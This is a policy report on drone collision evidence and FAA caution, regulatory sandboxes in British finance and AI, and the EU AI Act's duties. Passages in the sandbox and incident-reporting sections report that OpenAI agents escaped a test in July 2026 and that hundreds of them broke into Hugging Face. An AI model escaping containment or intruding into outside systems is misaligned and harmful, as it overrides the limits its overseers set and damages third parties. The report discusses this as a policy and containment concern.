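The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, according to FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. The reports come from pilots, police and the public, and many are doubtful. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet while approaching Kennedy Airport in New York, but an inspection found no damage. Safety+Health's *FAA* reports that the agency recorded 1,274 sightings from February to September 2016 and confirmed none of the possible collisions that some of them described.

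The number of reports also depends on the season. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 320 for the first quarter of 2026 and 601 for the second. But the second quarter of 2025 had 617, so the number fell slightly over the year. The last quarter of 2025 also had fewer reports (304) than the same quarter of 2019 (382). If drones near airports were becoming more dangerous as companies flew more, we would expect these figures to rise.

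Few reported drone sightings are close calls. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, reviewed 764 FAA reports and counted 27 real near misses, or 3.5 percent, according to AVweb's *Drone-Airplane Conflicts Are Rare*. The academy had an interest in a low number, but researchers at Bard College got a similar result. In 158 of the 921 incidents they examined, a drone came within 200 feet of a crewed aircraft, and in 28 the pilot took evasive action, according to an article from FEE, a free-market group.

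Airline pilots' reports are more worrying. The Independent carried an Associated Press analysis of near collisions involving passenger planes at the 30 busiest American airports. Drones accounted for 122 of the 240 reported over a decade, or about 12 a year, and for nearly two-thirds of those reported in 2024. These figures still depend on pilots correctly identifying a small object at high speed.

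A study around Dallas-Fort Worth airport avoided this problem by matching radio signals from drones with the positions that aircraft broadcast. General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023) reports that in three years and nearly 460,000 drone flights, a drone came within 500 feet of a crewed aircraft 24 times, or about once in 19,000 flights. The rate is probably higher than in most places because the airport is so busy. It also combines hobby and commercial flights, and the equipment detected only drones made by one manufacturer, DJI.

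### Collisions and who caused them

*NTSB Counts Three Confirmed And Three Suspected Drone Collisions* (Carey) gives the accident investigators' count for the early part of the record, starting in 2017. Several more collisions have happened since. The table lists eight collisions in the United States where investigators or the authorities identified the drone, but it may be incomplete.

| Date and place | What the drone hit | Who was flying the drone | Result |
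|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017, New York | Army helicopter | Private flyer | Minor damage |
| August 2018, Idaho | Hot-air balloon | Hobbyist | No significant damage |
| February 2020, California | Helicopter filming a race | Hired pilot | Scratched windscreen |
| September 2020, Los Angeles | Police helicopter | Private flyer | Emergency landing |
| December 2023, Florida | Helicopter | Hired pilot | Substantial damage to a rotor blade |
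| January 2025, place not given | Paraglider | Licensed pilot, purpose unclear | Emergency landing |
| January 2025, Los Angeles | Firefighting aircraft | Private flyer | Hole in the wing |
| July 2025, Texas | Military rescue helicopter | State police | Damaged tail rotor, emergency landing |

Nobody died in any of these accidents. Private flyers caused half of them, and the rules that delayed companies did not stop these flyers. In the New York case, NTSB's *Inflight collision of UAS and helicopter* attributes the collision to a pilot who deliberately flew the drone out of his own sight and did not fully know the regulations. The man whose drone hit the police helicopter had launched it out of curiosity as the helicopter flew towards an emergency near his home, according to CBS News' *Man pleads guilty to flying drone that hit LAPD helicopter*.

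A drone hit a firefighting aircraft working on the Palisades Fire. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) says the drone's pilot lost sight of it after flying it more than 1.5 miles to look at the fire damage, although the FAA had banned drones from the area. Repairs cost at least $65,169. Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire* (2025) reports that the aircraft was out of service for five days. The collision may therefore have done more harm by hampering the firefighting than by damaging the wing. AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which weighs only about 250 grams.

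Hired pilots caused two of the collisions, both while flying under Part 107. At the California race, the drone pilot could see the helicopter on his screen but kept following a truck. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on that collision also criticizes the planning, because the organizers held a meeting for the helicopter pilots but left out the drone pilots. In Florida, a drone was filming a construction site near an airport at 180 feet, under an FAA authorization that allowed only 150. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on that case adds that the pilot had not told the control tower about the flight, which the authorization also required. In 2016, the Inspector General had found some exemption holders similarly failing to follow the conditions of their FAA permission.

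GAO's *Drone Deliveries Expected to Increase Substantially As Concerns About Safety Remain* (2026) reports that more than a million commercial drones were in use by the end of 2025, and two known collisions is a small number for an industry of that size. But nobody publishes the total number of commercial flights, so we can't calculate a collision rate for companies and compare it with the hobbyists' rate.

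Early reports can also blame the wrong group. Officials first said that the drone in the Texas collision was an unauthorized private one, but it was part of the rescue effort, according to DroneXL's *Authorized Drone Disrupts Rescue Helicopter Kerrville* (2025). In other cases nobody finds the drone. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* concludes that a drone probably hit a Los Angeles news helicopter in 2019, although a search did not find the drone.

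A count of collisions misses some of the harm. In 2017, firefighters in Montana temporarily stopped flying helicopters over a large blaze because someone had spotted a drone, Scientific American reported. The count also leaves out harm to people and property on the ground. On November 20, 2026, an Amazon drone in a Detroit suburb hit a fibre-optic cable after delivering a package and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. It fell onto a neighbour's roof and got tangled in power lines. Amazon said nobody was hurt. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation. Walmart and Amazon had together made more than two million drone deliveries by August 2026, but without a full count of crashes, nobody can calculate a crash rate.

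### The estimate from bird strikes

Before there were any drone collisions to count, Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Do Consumer Drones Endanger the National Airspace?*, used bird strikes to estimate the danger from drones. They compared the 13,414 bird strikes reported in 2014 with the roughly 10 billion birds in American airspace and, assuming that birds fly half the time, calculated one strike for every 3.3 billion hours of bird flight. From strike reports, they estimated that a 2-kilogram animal damages the aircraft in about 20 percent of strikes and injures or kills someone in about 0.2 percent. If drones behave like birds of that weight, a drone will injure or kill someone on board about once every 187 million years of flying time.

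Dourado and Hammond's estimated collision rate was far too low. At one collision per 3.3 billion hours, the eight collisions in the table would have taken about 26 billion hours of flying. A generous assumption is that Americans have owned 5 million drones and flown each for 100 hours, for a total of 500 million hours. The real rate would then be about 50 times the estimate. They had expected their estimate to be too high, because people, unlike birds, can plan to avoid aircraft.

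People also fly drones towards things that attract aircraft. Four of the eight collisions happened at a race, a police call, a wildfire and a flood. Flying's *Drone ‘Hot Spots’ May Create Elevated Risk for Midair Collisions* describes research for the FAA that found unexpectedly heavy drone traffic around airports and heliports, often at heights that crewed aircraft use. Many of the drone pilots were breaking altitude limits.

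The assumption about damage is also doubtful. Dourado and Hammond acknowledge that drones are made of harder materials than birds, and that the FAA required engine makers to test for bird strikes but not drone strikes. In 2021 a 0.57-kilogram drone went through the windscreen of a Chilean Navy helicopter and injured someone inside, according to Aerossurance's *Drone / Helicopter Mid Air Collision over Los Angeles City Hall*. Bird data can also support very different conclusions. McNabb (2016), in *Is Drone Risk Extreme or Minimal?*, contrasts the Mercatus estimate with an earlier study by AeroKinetics, a defence firm, that also used bird strikes but found a serious danger.

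Still, multiplying the injury estimate by 50 leaves a very small risk per hour. Airliners also seem to withstand most bird strikes. In 25 years of American data, only one fatal wildlife strike involved a commercial airline, and that plane hit deer on a runway. So the conclusion that small drones pose little danger to airline passengers may be right, even though the calculation behind it was badly wrong.

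### What accident-free flights can prove

After *n* flights with no collision, we can be 95 percent confident that the true collision rate is below about 3/*n* per flight. If the chance of a collision on each flight is *p*, the chance of completing *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, or *p* is about 3/*n*.

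The table applies this to the FAA's pilot programmes, on the assumption that none of their drones hit a crewed aircraft.

| Flights | Number | Highest collision rate consistent with no collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Integration Pilot Program | 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| BEYOND, flights beyond the pilot's sight | 44,000 | 1 in 14,700 |
| Two other partnership programmes | 85,753 | 1 in 28,600 |
| All of these together | About 151,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
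| BEYOND, without a visual observer | Under 763 | About 1 in 250 |

Even the combined limit is not very reassuring, since one collision in 50,000 flights would mean 20 collisions in a year with a million flights. The real rate is probably much lower, but the programmes were too small to show it. The last row matters most for the rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight, because companies want to fly without observers. The calculation also assumes that every flight carries the same risk, but two participants made nearly all the BEYOND flights in their own local conditions.

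This is partly a result of the restrictions. The FAA wanted evidence of safety before it allowed more flights, but companies needed to fly to produce that evidence. The FAA could have resolved this problem by allowing many more flights where a collision was unlikely or would do little damage.

### What the delay itself prevented

The delay to Part 107 could only have prevented accidents that companies would have had under an earlier version of the rule. That version would surely also have kept drones low and away from other aircraft.

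Hobbyists are the best comparison. Dourado and Hammond thought there were probably more than a million drones in the country by March 2016, with no collisions. By the same reasoning as above, zero collisions means the expected number was probably no more than three. If companies had flown as much as hobbyists, with the same risk per flight, they would probably have added at most three collisions over those years. Their pilots would also have had to pass a test, which hobbyists did not.

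This could be too optimistic. Some drone pilots don't notice when they hit something, and a company filming an event or a building site near an airport may work closer to aircraft than a typical hobbyist. But even if the true number of collisions were several times higher, those since 2017 suggest that most would have caused repairs and emergency landings, not deaths. Preventing them is a small benefit compared with years of lost commercial flying.

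The claim that delay protected the public is stronger for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The New York and Palisades Fire collisions both happened on such flights, and neither pilot knew what was near the drone. A company with a good way to detect other aircraft would be much safer than these two men. However, some aircraft do not broadcast their position, and the FAA has little evidence of how well drones avoid them without an observer. Some of the delay in allowing these flights probably prevented accidents, although nobody can say how many.

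Holding back companies does nothing about people who ignore the rules. Better detection and enforcement should help more with them. A later update to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) describes a December 2025 law that lets state and local police act against drones that pose a credible threat, including at airports.

### The National Academies and the risks of keeping drones grounded

In 2018 a committee of scientists and engineers told the FAA that it was too cautious about drones. Its report, the National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), was required by Congress and sponsored by the FAA (Werfelman, 2018, *‘Overly Conservative’*). The report concluded that "fear of making a mistake" drove the agency's attitude to risk. Staff could damage their careers by approving something that went wrong, and the FAA often rewarded them for avoiding risk, even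 to excess. The agency had achieved its excellent safety record with airliners by tolerating almost no risk, and it was applying the same standard to drones, which have nobody on board.

The committee also criticized FAA staff for judging risks by opinion more than by measurement, so the same application could get different answers. Staff kept asking for more data about each uncertainty while refusing the flights that would have produced the data. The committee pointed out that a risk can be uncertain without being high.

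Its main argument was that the FAA was counting the risks drones add but not the ones they remove. The agency treats the existing situation as safe because a worker's fall from a mobile phone mast is not an aviation accident, even if a drone could have inspected the mast instead. The committee wanted the FAA to allow any drone operation that reduced the total risk to people, even if it added some risk in the air.

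The report made 11 recommendations. FAA staff should begin by asking how they could approve a request, and anyone voting no should explain what would change their mind. The agency should publish numerical safety standards and compare drone risks with risks people already accept. For very low-risk operations, it could require insurance instead of a safety analysis. It should also set time limits for reviews and work with companies to create a central store of safety data within about a year.

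Comparing total risks is the right principle, but the committee's summary includes only examples, with no estimate of how many lives drones would save. A drone can inspect a mast but cannot repair it, so workers would still have to make some of the climbs. The committee also heard from companies that stood to gain from looser rules, such as Google and PrecisionHawk, although it consulted other governments and people inside the FAA too.

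FAA executives already said they favoured matching scrutiny to risk, but the committee complained that this did not happen in practice, and some of the agency's own staff agreed. The FAA has since moved slowly towards several of the committee's recommendations. Its proposed Part 108 would require less of low-risk operators than of high-risk ones. But in 2025 auditors were still telling the agency to build a single searchable database of flights beyond the pilot's sight, seven years after the committee had asked for something similar.

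The best argument for the FAA's caution is that one collision could kill everyone on an airliner. Suppose that a million drone flights save one life by replacing dangerous work, and that an airliner carries 150 people. Drones then save lives overall only if they bring down fewer than one airliner per 150 million flights. Confirming this from a clean record alone would take 450 million flights, or 450 years at a million flights a year. The FAA cannot get that evidence by waiting for data from small trials. It would do better to test what a drone does to an engine and keep drones out of the paths that airliners use. A drone inspecting a mast far from any airport hardly adds to the danger to airliners, so that danger is a poor reason to delay approving such flights.

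## Regulatory sandboxes in British finance and in AI

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which selected firms test products under adapted or relaxed rules for a limited time. It lets regulators gather the kind of safety evidence that the FAA lacked on drones. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the first sandbox in 2016, and more than 50 countries now have them. The British sandbox probably helped firms raise money, but nobody seems to have measured how those firms' customers fared. AI sandboxes are newer and much smaller. They suit products built on AI, such as a chatbot that renews prescriptions, better than they suit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

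### How the British sandbox works

Britain prohibits firms from offering many financial services without authorisation from the FCA. A start-up with an unusual product may struggle to get it. The sandbox lets the start-up try the product on real customers first.

Firms of any size can apply, including banks that the FCA already regulates. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five criteria. The product must involve British financial services, be genuinely innovative, have an identifiable benefit for consumers, need a sandbox test and be ready for one. Staff make a first check in 2 to 3 weeks, and a panel of senior officials aims to decide in another 8 to 12 weeks, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*.

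The FCA has become much more selective in choosing firms for its sandbox. It accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants, or 34 percent, but its *Innovation Insights* reports a rate of 13 percent for 2025, or about 12 firms from 95 applications. The FCA often rejects products that have become conventional, such as "buy now, pay later" loans, and sends some of those firms to its ordinary procedures.

The FCA's sandbox relaxes regulation less than its name might suggest. Most start-ups get a restricted authorisation, which means they must meet requirements in proportion to their test and may not do more business than their testing plan allows. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* explains that the agency can also waive its own rules, but not national or international law. If neither a waiver nor guidance would work, the agency can promise in a letter not to discipline the firm over the test, though customers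 can still hold the firm liable.

Every firm must have a plan for ending its test at any point with minimal harm to customers. The FCA adds safeguards to fit the product. It required many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95 percent of the value, so the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover those loans. When firms tested automated financial advice, a qualified adviser usually checked it.

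A test normally lasts about six months. The firm then sends the FCA a final report and can apply to have its restrictions lifted. In the first cohort, 75 percent of firms completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were moving towards a wider launch. One firm in the first year used its exit plan because too few customers signed up.

The sandbox could not remove every obstacle. Some banks refused to open accounts for firms in it, and start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the initial requirements for insurers.

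### The effect on fundraising

The main evidence that the sandbox helped firms comes from Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues' *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), which found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. Entry also improved survival rates and increased patenting.

An earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), uses investment deals from early 2014 to mid-2019 recorded in PitchBook, a commercial database. By mid-2019, the FCA had admitted 118 firms in five cohorts. Removing large firms and those with missing data left 56.

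Comparing these firms with ordinary start-ups could mislead, since the FCA picks promising ones. Cornelli and colleagues therefore used the staggered entry dates. They compared firms that entered in November 2016, for example, with firms that the FCA admitted later. In simplified form, they estimated:

**log(1 + money raised) = β × (1 after entry, 0 before) + firm effect + quarter effect**

The firm effect controls for lasting differences between firms, and the quarter effect controls for booms and slumps that affect all of them. β is then the average change after a firm enters the sandbox. A second test compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 outside firms of similar age, industry and location, and gave almost the same result.

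The 50 percent increase is a rise of about 3 percentage points, because firms raised money in only 6.1 percent of quarters. The 15 percent figure is a rough estimate. The researchers added 1 to every amount because zero has no logarithm, and with so many zeros, the size of β depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or in millions. The two results are also hard to reconcile, because if firms raised money 50 percent more often but only 15 percent more in total, their average deal must have shrunk by almost a quarter. Cornelli and colleagues report that other ways of handling the zeros gave similar results, so the direction of the effect is probably right even if its size is uncertain.

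Staggered entry does not rule out selection completely. A firm may apply when it is ready to expand, which is also when it would look for investors. But the firms did not raise unusually large amounts just before they entered, which makes this explanation less likely.

Investors may also have treated admission as a seal of approval, although the FCA tells applicants that it cannot endorse their business. Funding rose soon after entry, before most firms could have shown much progress, and the effect faded after about two years. Small and young firms gained most, and more of the money came from new and foreign investors, who would have known least about them. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, so the FCA's advice on regulation probably helped too.

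*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and other firms in the industry raised money more often after a year. If the seal explains much of the gain, similar firms outside the sandbox might instead have lost investors to those inside. One possible reason for the increases is that competitors can copy a solution the FCA has accepted. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA to let investors certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

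This finding is suggestive at best. It covers about 20 industries, and the researchers tested several quarters, so some results could be due to chance. An industry about to grow might also attract both sandbox applicants and other start-ups.

Hellmann and colleagues found no sign that firms did better after entering than before, which seems to contradict the other study.

| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
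|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms | 54 | 38 |
| Matched outside firms | 158 | 38 |
| Share of quarters in which sandbox firms raised money | 6.1 percent | 17.4 percent |
| Change in that share after entry | Up 3.3 points | Down 0.9 points, not statistically significant |

However, the margin of error on the 0.9 points is about 7 points either way, so a gain of 3.3 points is well within it. The second study is too small to overturn the first. Its firms also raised money almost three times as often as those in the first study, so the two samples must have been quite different.

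### Customers and rules

Both studies measure outcomes for firms, but a regulator should care at least as much about customers. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effect on consumers, and no study yet seems to have counted losses or complaints from sandbox tests. The FCA reported in 2017 that every test had followed its standard safeguards. It also described some benefits, such as transfers to South Africa that cost 5 to 50 percent less than the best alternative. But these are individual cases, and the FCA was reviewing its own programme.

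There is also little evidence that tests led to better rules. The FCA says it uses what it learns from them to make policy. It has admitted a group of firms to test stablecoins (digital currencies designed to keep a steady value) before its new rules on cryptoassets, and one sandbox firm contributed to a consultation and to consumer research. Neither example shows that a test changed a rule. The FAA had the same difficulty linking its drone pilot programmes to changes in its rules.

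### AI sandboxes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. A June 2026 amendment moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, and 16 had not announced any plans. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) also reports one working sandbox in May 2026, though it may be repeating the older count.

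Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 and admitted 12 high-risk AI systems, a category that covers sensitive uses such as healthcare and employment. That December, the Spanish authority drew on the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. This is a clearer example of a regulator learning something useful than the FCA's examples, although guidelines are easier to produce than rules.

A company in an EU sandbox can develop and test its system under a regulator's supervision and later use the records to help show that it complies with the AI Act. If the company follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, it won't face fines for violations during the test, but it must still pay for any damage it causes to others. This liability seems reasonable, since the people harmed may not have chosen to take part, though critics think it could put developers off.

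Companies may have a simpler reason to stay away from sandboxes for now, because the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Protection from fines under those duties is worth little before then, though a sandbox could still help a company prepare.

Another worry is that companies will choose the most lenient country. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that different national approaches could also lead to different readings of the same law. On 4 December 2026 the member states announced common principles for sandboxes in general, which call for procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm and guidance on evaluating results (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles are not binding, as Divissenko (2026),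 in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, notes of the Commission's proposal for them.

The amendment also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to open an EU-wide sandbox. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says smaller companies would have priority. The AI Office supervises products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so a frontier developer could probably take part.

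### Utah, other states and the SANDBOX Act

Utah has one of the most active American schemes. A company signs an agreement with the state that can set terms for compensating users, correcting violations within a given time and fines. The agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the company can request one 12-month extension, under the Utah Code's *Program extension* (2026). The state's AI office must report its findings and recommend legislation to a committee of the Utah Legislature every year, giving the state a regular way to turn test results into rules.

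Few companies participate. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists three that had agreements by January 2026. ElizaChat offers a mental health app for teenagers, Dentacor helps diagnose dental conditions, and Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce has since announced more pilots and brought in outside evaluators.

Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that doctors reviewed every renewal in the first phase, but the company expected to move to full automation soon. The pilot excludes controlled substances and high-risk medicines. It also depends on federal regulators not intervening, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

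The safeguards resemble the FCA's for automated financial advice, but Utah left important people out. The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to halt it because automatic renewals could miss side effects or drug interactions. None of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. The board's objection is medical, though it may also have an interest in protecting doctors' work. The state could test the objection by publishing how often the reviewing doctors overruled the chatbot.

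Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandbox frameworks, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years.

Ten years is 20 times as long as a normal FCA test. By then a product could have millions of users and an industry that depends on it, so Collingridge's warning about late control would apply. Shorter waivers that the government renews only after seeing results would avoid much of this problem. The bill would matter mostly for AI in regulated fields such as medicine or aviation, because few federal rules cover model training, which leaves little to waive there.

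### Whether a sandbox can contain a frontier model

Suppose a payment company tests its service on 3,000 customers, each with at most £500 in an account. The customers can lose at most £1.5 million. The FCA can require the company to hold that much in reserve, and can end the test. These safeguards work because the possible harm grows with the number of customers, money can repair most of it, and closing the service stops it.

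A limit of 3,000 users would do much less to contain a frontier model. The model is a computer file that anyone with a copy can run. If the developer publishes the file or a thief steals it, ending the test does not delete the copies. Even without a copy, one user could seriously harm people outside the test, for example by using the model to plan a cyberattack.

Some models can also act on outside systems without a malicious user. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face could be affected without being a customer in any trial. A regulator can cap the number of users by agreement, but keeping an agent out of other people's computers requires working technical barriers.

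A small trial also provides little evidence about rare harms. If 3,000 users had no serious incidents, the calculation used for accident-free drone flights would show only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. With 100 million users, that could still mean up to 100,000 incidents. A payment company could refund customers after most such incidents, but a refund would not undo the damage from a successful attack on a hospital's computers.

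A sandbox for frontier models would therefore have to be more like a secure laboratory. The developer would test the model on isolated computers, protect the model file from theft and add outside connections gradually. The regulator would need experts to check these measures, and Stan reports that the EU's evaluation unit has only 36 staff.

Products built on these models are easier to contain. Utah can limit Doctronic to certain medicines and require a doctor's approval, regardless of what the underlying model can do elsewhere. The main risk is that the state drops those limits before it has good evidence.

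Frontier AI developers also have less reason to join a sandbox than British financial start-ups do. A start-up enters the FCA's sandbox because it may not be able to operate legally otherwise. Most frontier developers can already train and release models, so they can decline to join a voluntary sandbox if they dislike its conditions. Those conditions would constrain them only if the law first required permission to release a model.

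## The European Union's AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on frontier developers and lets regulators restrict or withdraw a model after its release, but it doesn't require developers to get permission before they release one. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is a useful case of lawmakers starting early. The part lawmakers drafted first, on high-risk uses of AI, has not yet taken effect because the EU postponed it in July 2026. Lawmakers added the part on general-purpose models late in the negotiations and left most of its details to a code of practice. That part took effect on time, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

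### A law drafted before ChatGPT

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI products by their intended use. Software for ranking job applicants would face strict duties, for example, but a spam filter would not. This approach suited the AI products of the time, most of which did a single job, but it didn't suit ChatGPT, because one model can rank applicants, write malware or plan a holiday, and its developer can't know in advance which a customer will want.

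*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how lawmakers added a section on models to the draft Act after ChatGPT appeared. They also distinguished a model, essentially a file of trained numbers, from an AI system, a product that uses a model. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

The AI Act's duties begin in stages, and an amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed some of the dates in July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives the early dates below, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, gives the postponed ones.

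| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

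### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education and law enforcement. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage the software's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records, let a human intervene and make sure the software is accurate enough. The Act does not define how accurate the software must be. European standards bodies are supposed to supply details like this in technical standards, and regulators will presume that a company following those standards complies with the Act.

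The duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on what the model can do. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

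A code of practice spells out these duties in detail. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed the code but Meta did not. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

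The safety part of the code is largely performance-based. A company writes its own safety framework, decides what level of risk is acceptable, and explains to the Commission's AI Office how its tests and safeguards keep a model within that level. This lets the company adopt new methods without waiting for anyone to amend the code, but it also gives the company a lot of influence over the standard it has to meet.

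Leaving details to a code can also reopen political questions that lawmakers thought they had settled. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen while the code was being drafted, insisted that providers must assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy because the Act already required it.

### What can change without a new law

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common approximation is:

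**Training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the stricter duties apply.

Any fixed threshold will become outdated as training gets more efficient. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and the presumption would no longer cover it. The Commission can still designate such a model individually. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

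To change the threshold itself, the Commission adopts a delegated act, a binding measure it writes under powers the original law gives it. It consults national experts and sends the text to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The change takes effect unless either objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

| Change | Procedure | Who can stop it |
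|---|---|---|
| A different compute threshold | Delegated act | Parliament or Council |
| A new high-risk use within the eight areas | Delegated act, if the risk is comparable to those listed | Parliament or Council |
| A ninth area, or a new ban | New law | Parliament or Council |
| Different methods in the code of practice | Experts revise the code and the Commission approves it | Companies can refuse to sign |
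| A new official reading of an unclear term | Commission rewrites its guidelines | Courts can reject the reading |

The Omnibus shows how long a new law takes even when it is urgent. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans began on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

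### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards, the procedures for checking products and the Commission's guidelines were not ready. The Commission had asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. Without the standards, the maker of recruitment software would have had to decide for itself how accurate its product needed to be, and might have learned later that regulators disagreed. Small companies would have found this especially hard.

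Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. The Commission proposed the Omnibus that November. Parliament and the Council agreed on it in May 2026, after talks failed in April, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its signature to 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore spent money earlier than necessary, unlike those that had correctly bet on a delay.

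AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the Omnibus also exempted AI in machinery from double regulation under the Act and the EU's machinery rules, after lobbying by the German chancellor. This is clearer evidence of industry's influence than the postponement, because missing standards would justify a delay but not an exemption. But the EU refused to pause the duties for general-purpose models. CMS, another law firm, sees the Omnibus as an adjustment to the timetable and not a change of direction, which seems right except for the machinery exemption.

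Digital rights groups objected that the delay would let employers, banks and police forces go on using AI to make decisions about people without the promised safeguards. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, the delay is 16 months. The harm could last longer than that. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Act has a grace period, whose scope the Omnibus clarified, for products already on sale when the duties begin. These products generally do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 would have had to comply under the original dates, but may now be exempt for years. How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their products and what regulators count as a significant change.

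The EU had alternatives to postponing everything. The Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself when standards are late. Lawmakers could also have started the duties on time and held back the fines for a year, as they had done for general-purpose models. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin once the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but could cause the same problem again if the standards are still unfinished by then.

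### Which incidents companies must report

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. Of the about 1,200 agents involved, 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the Act required it to.

Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Herbosch points out that lawmakers had written the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the section on models. An incident counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

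- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
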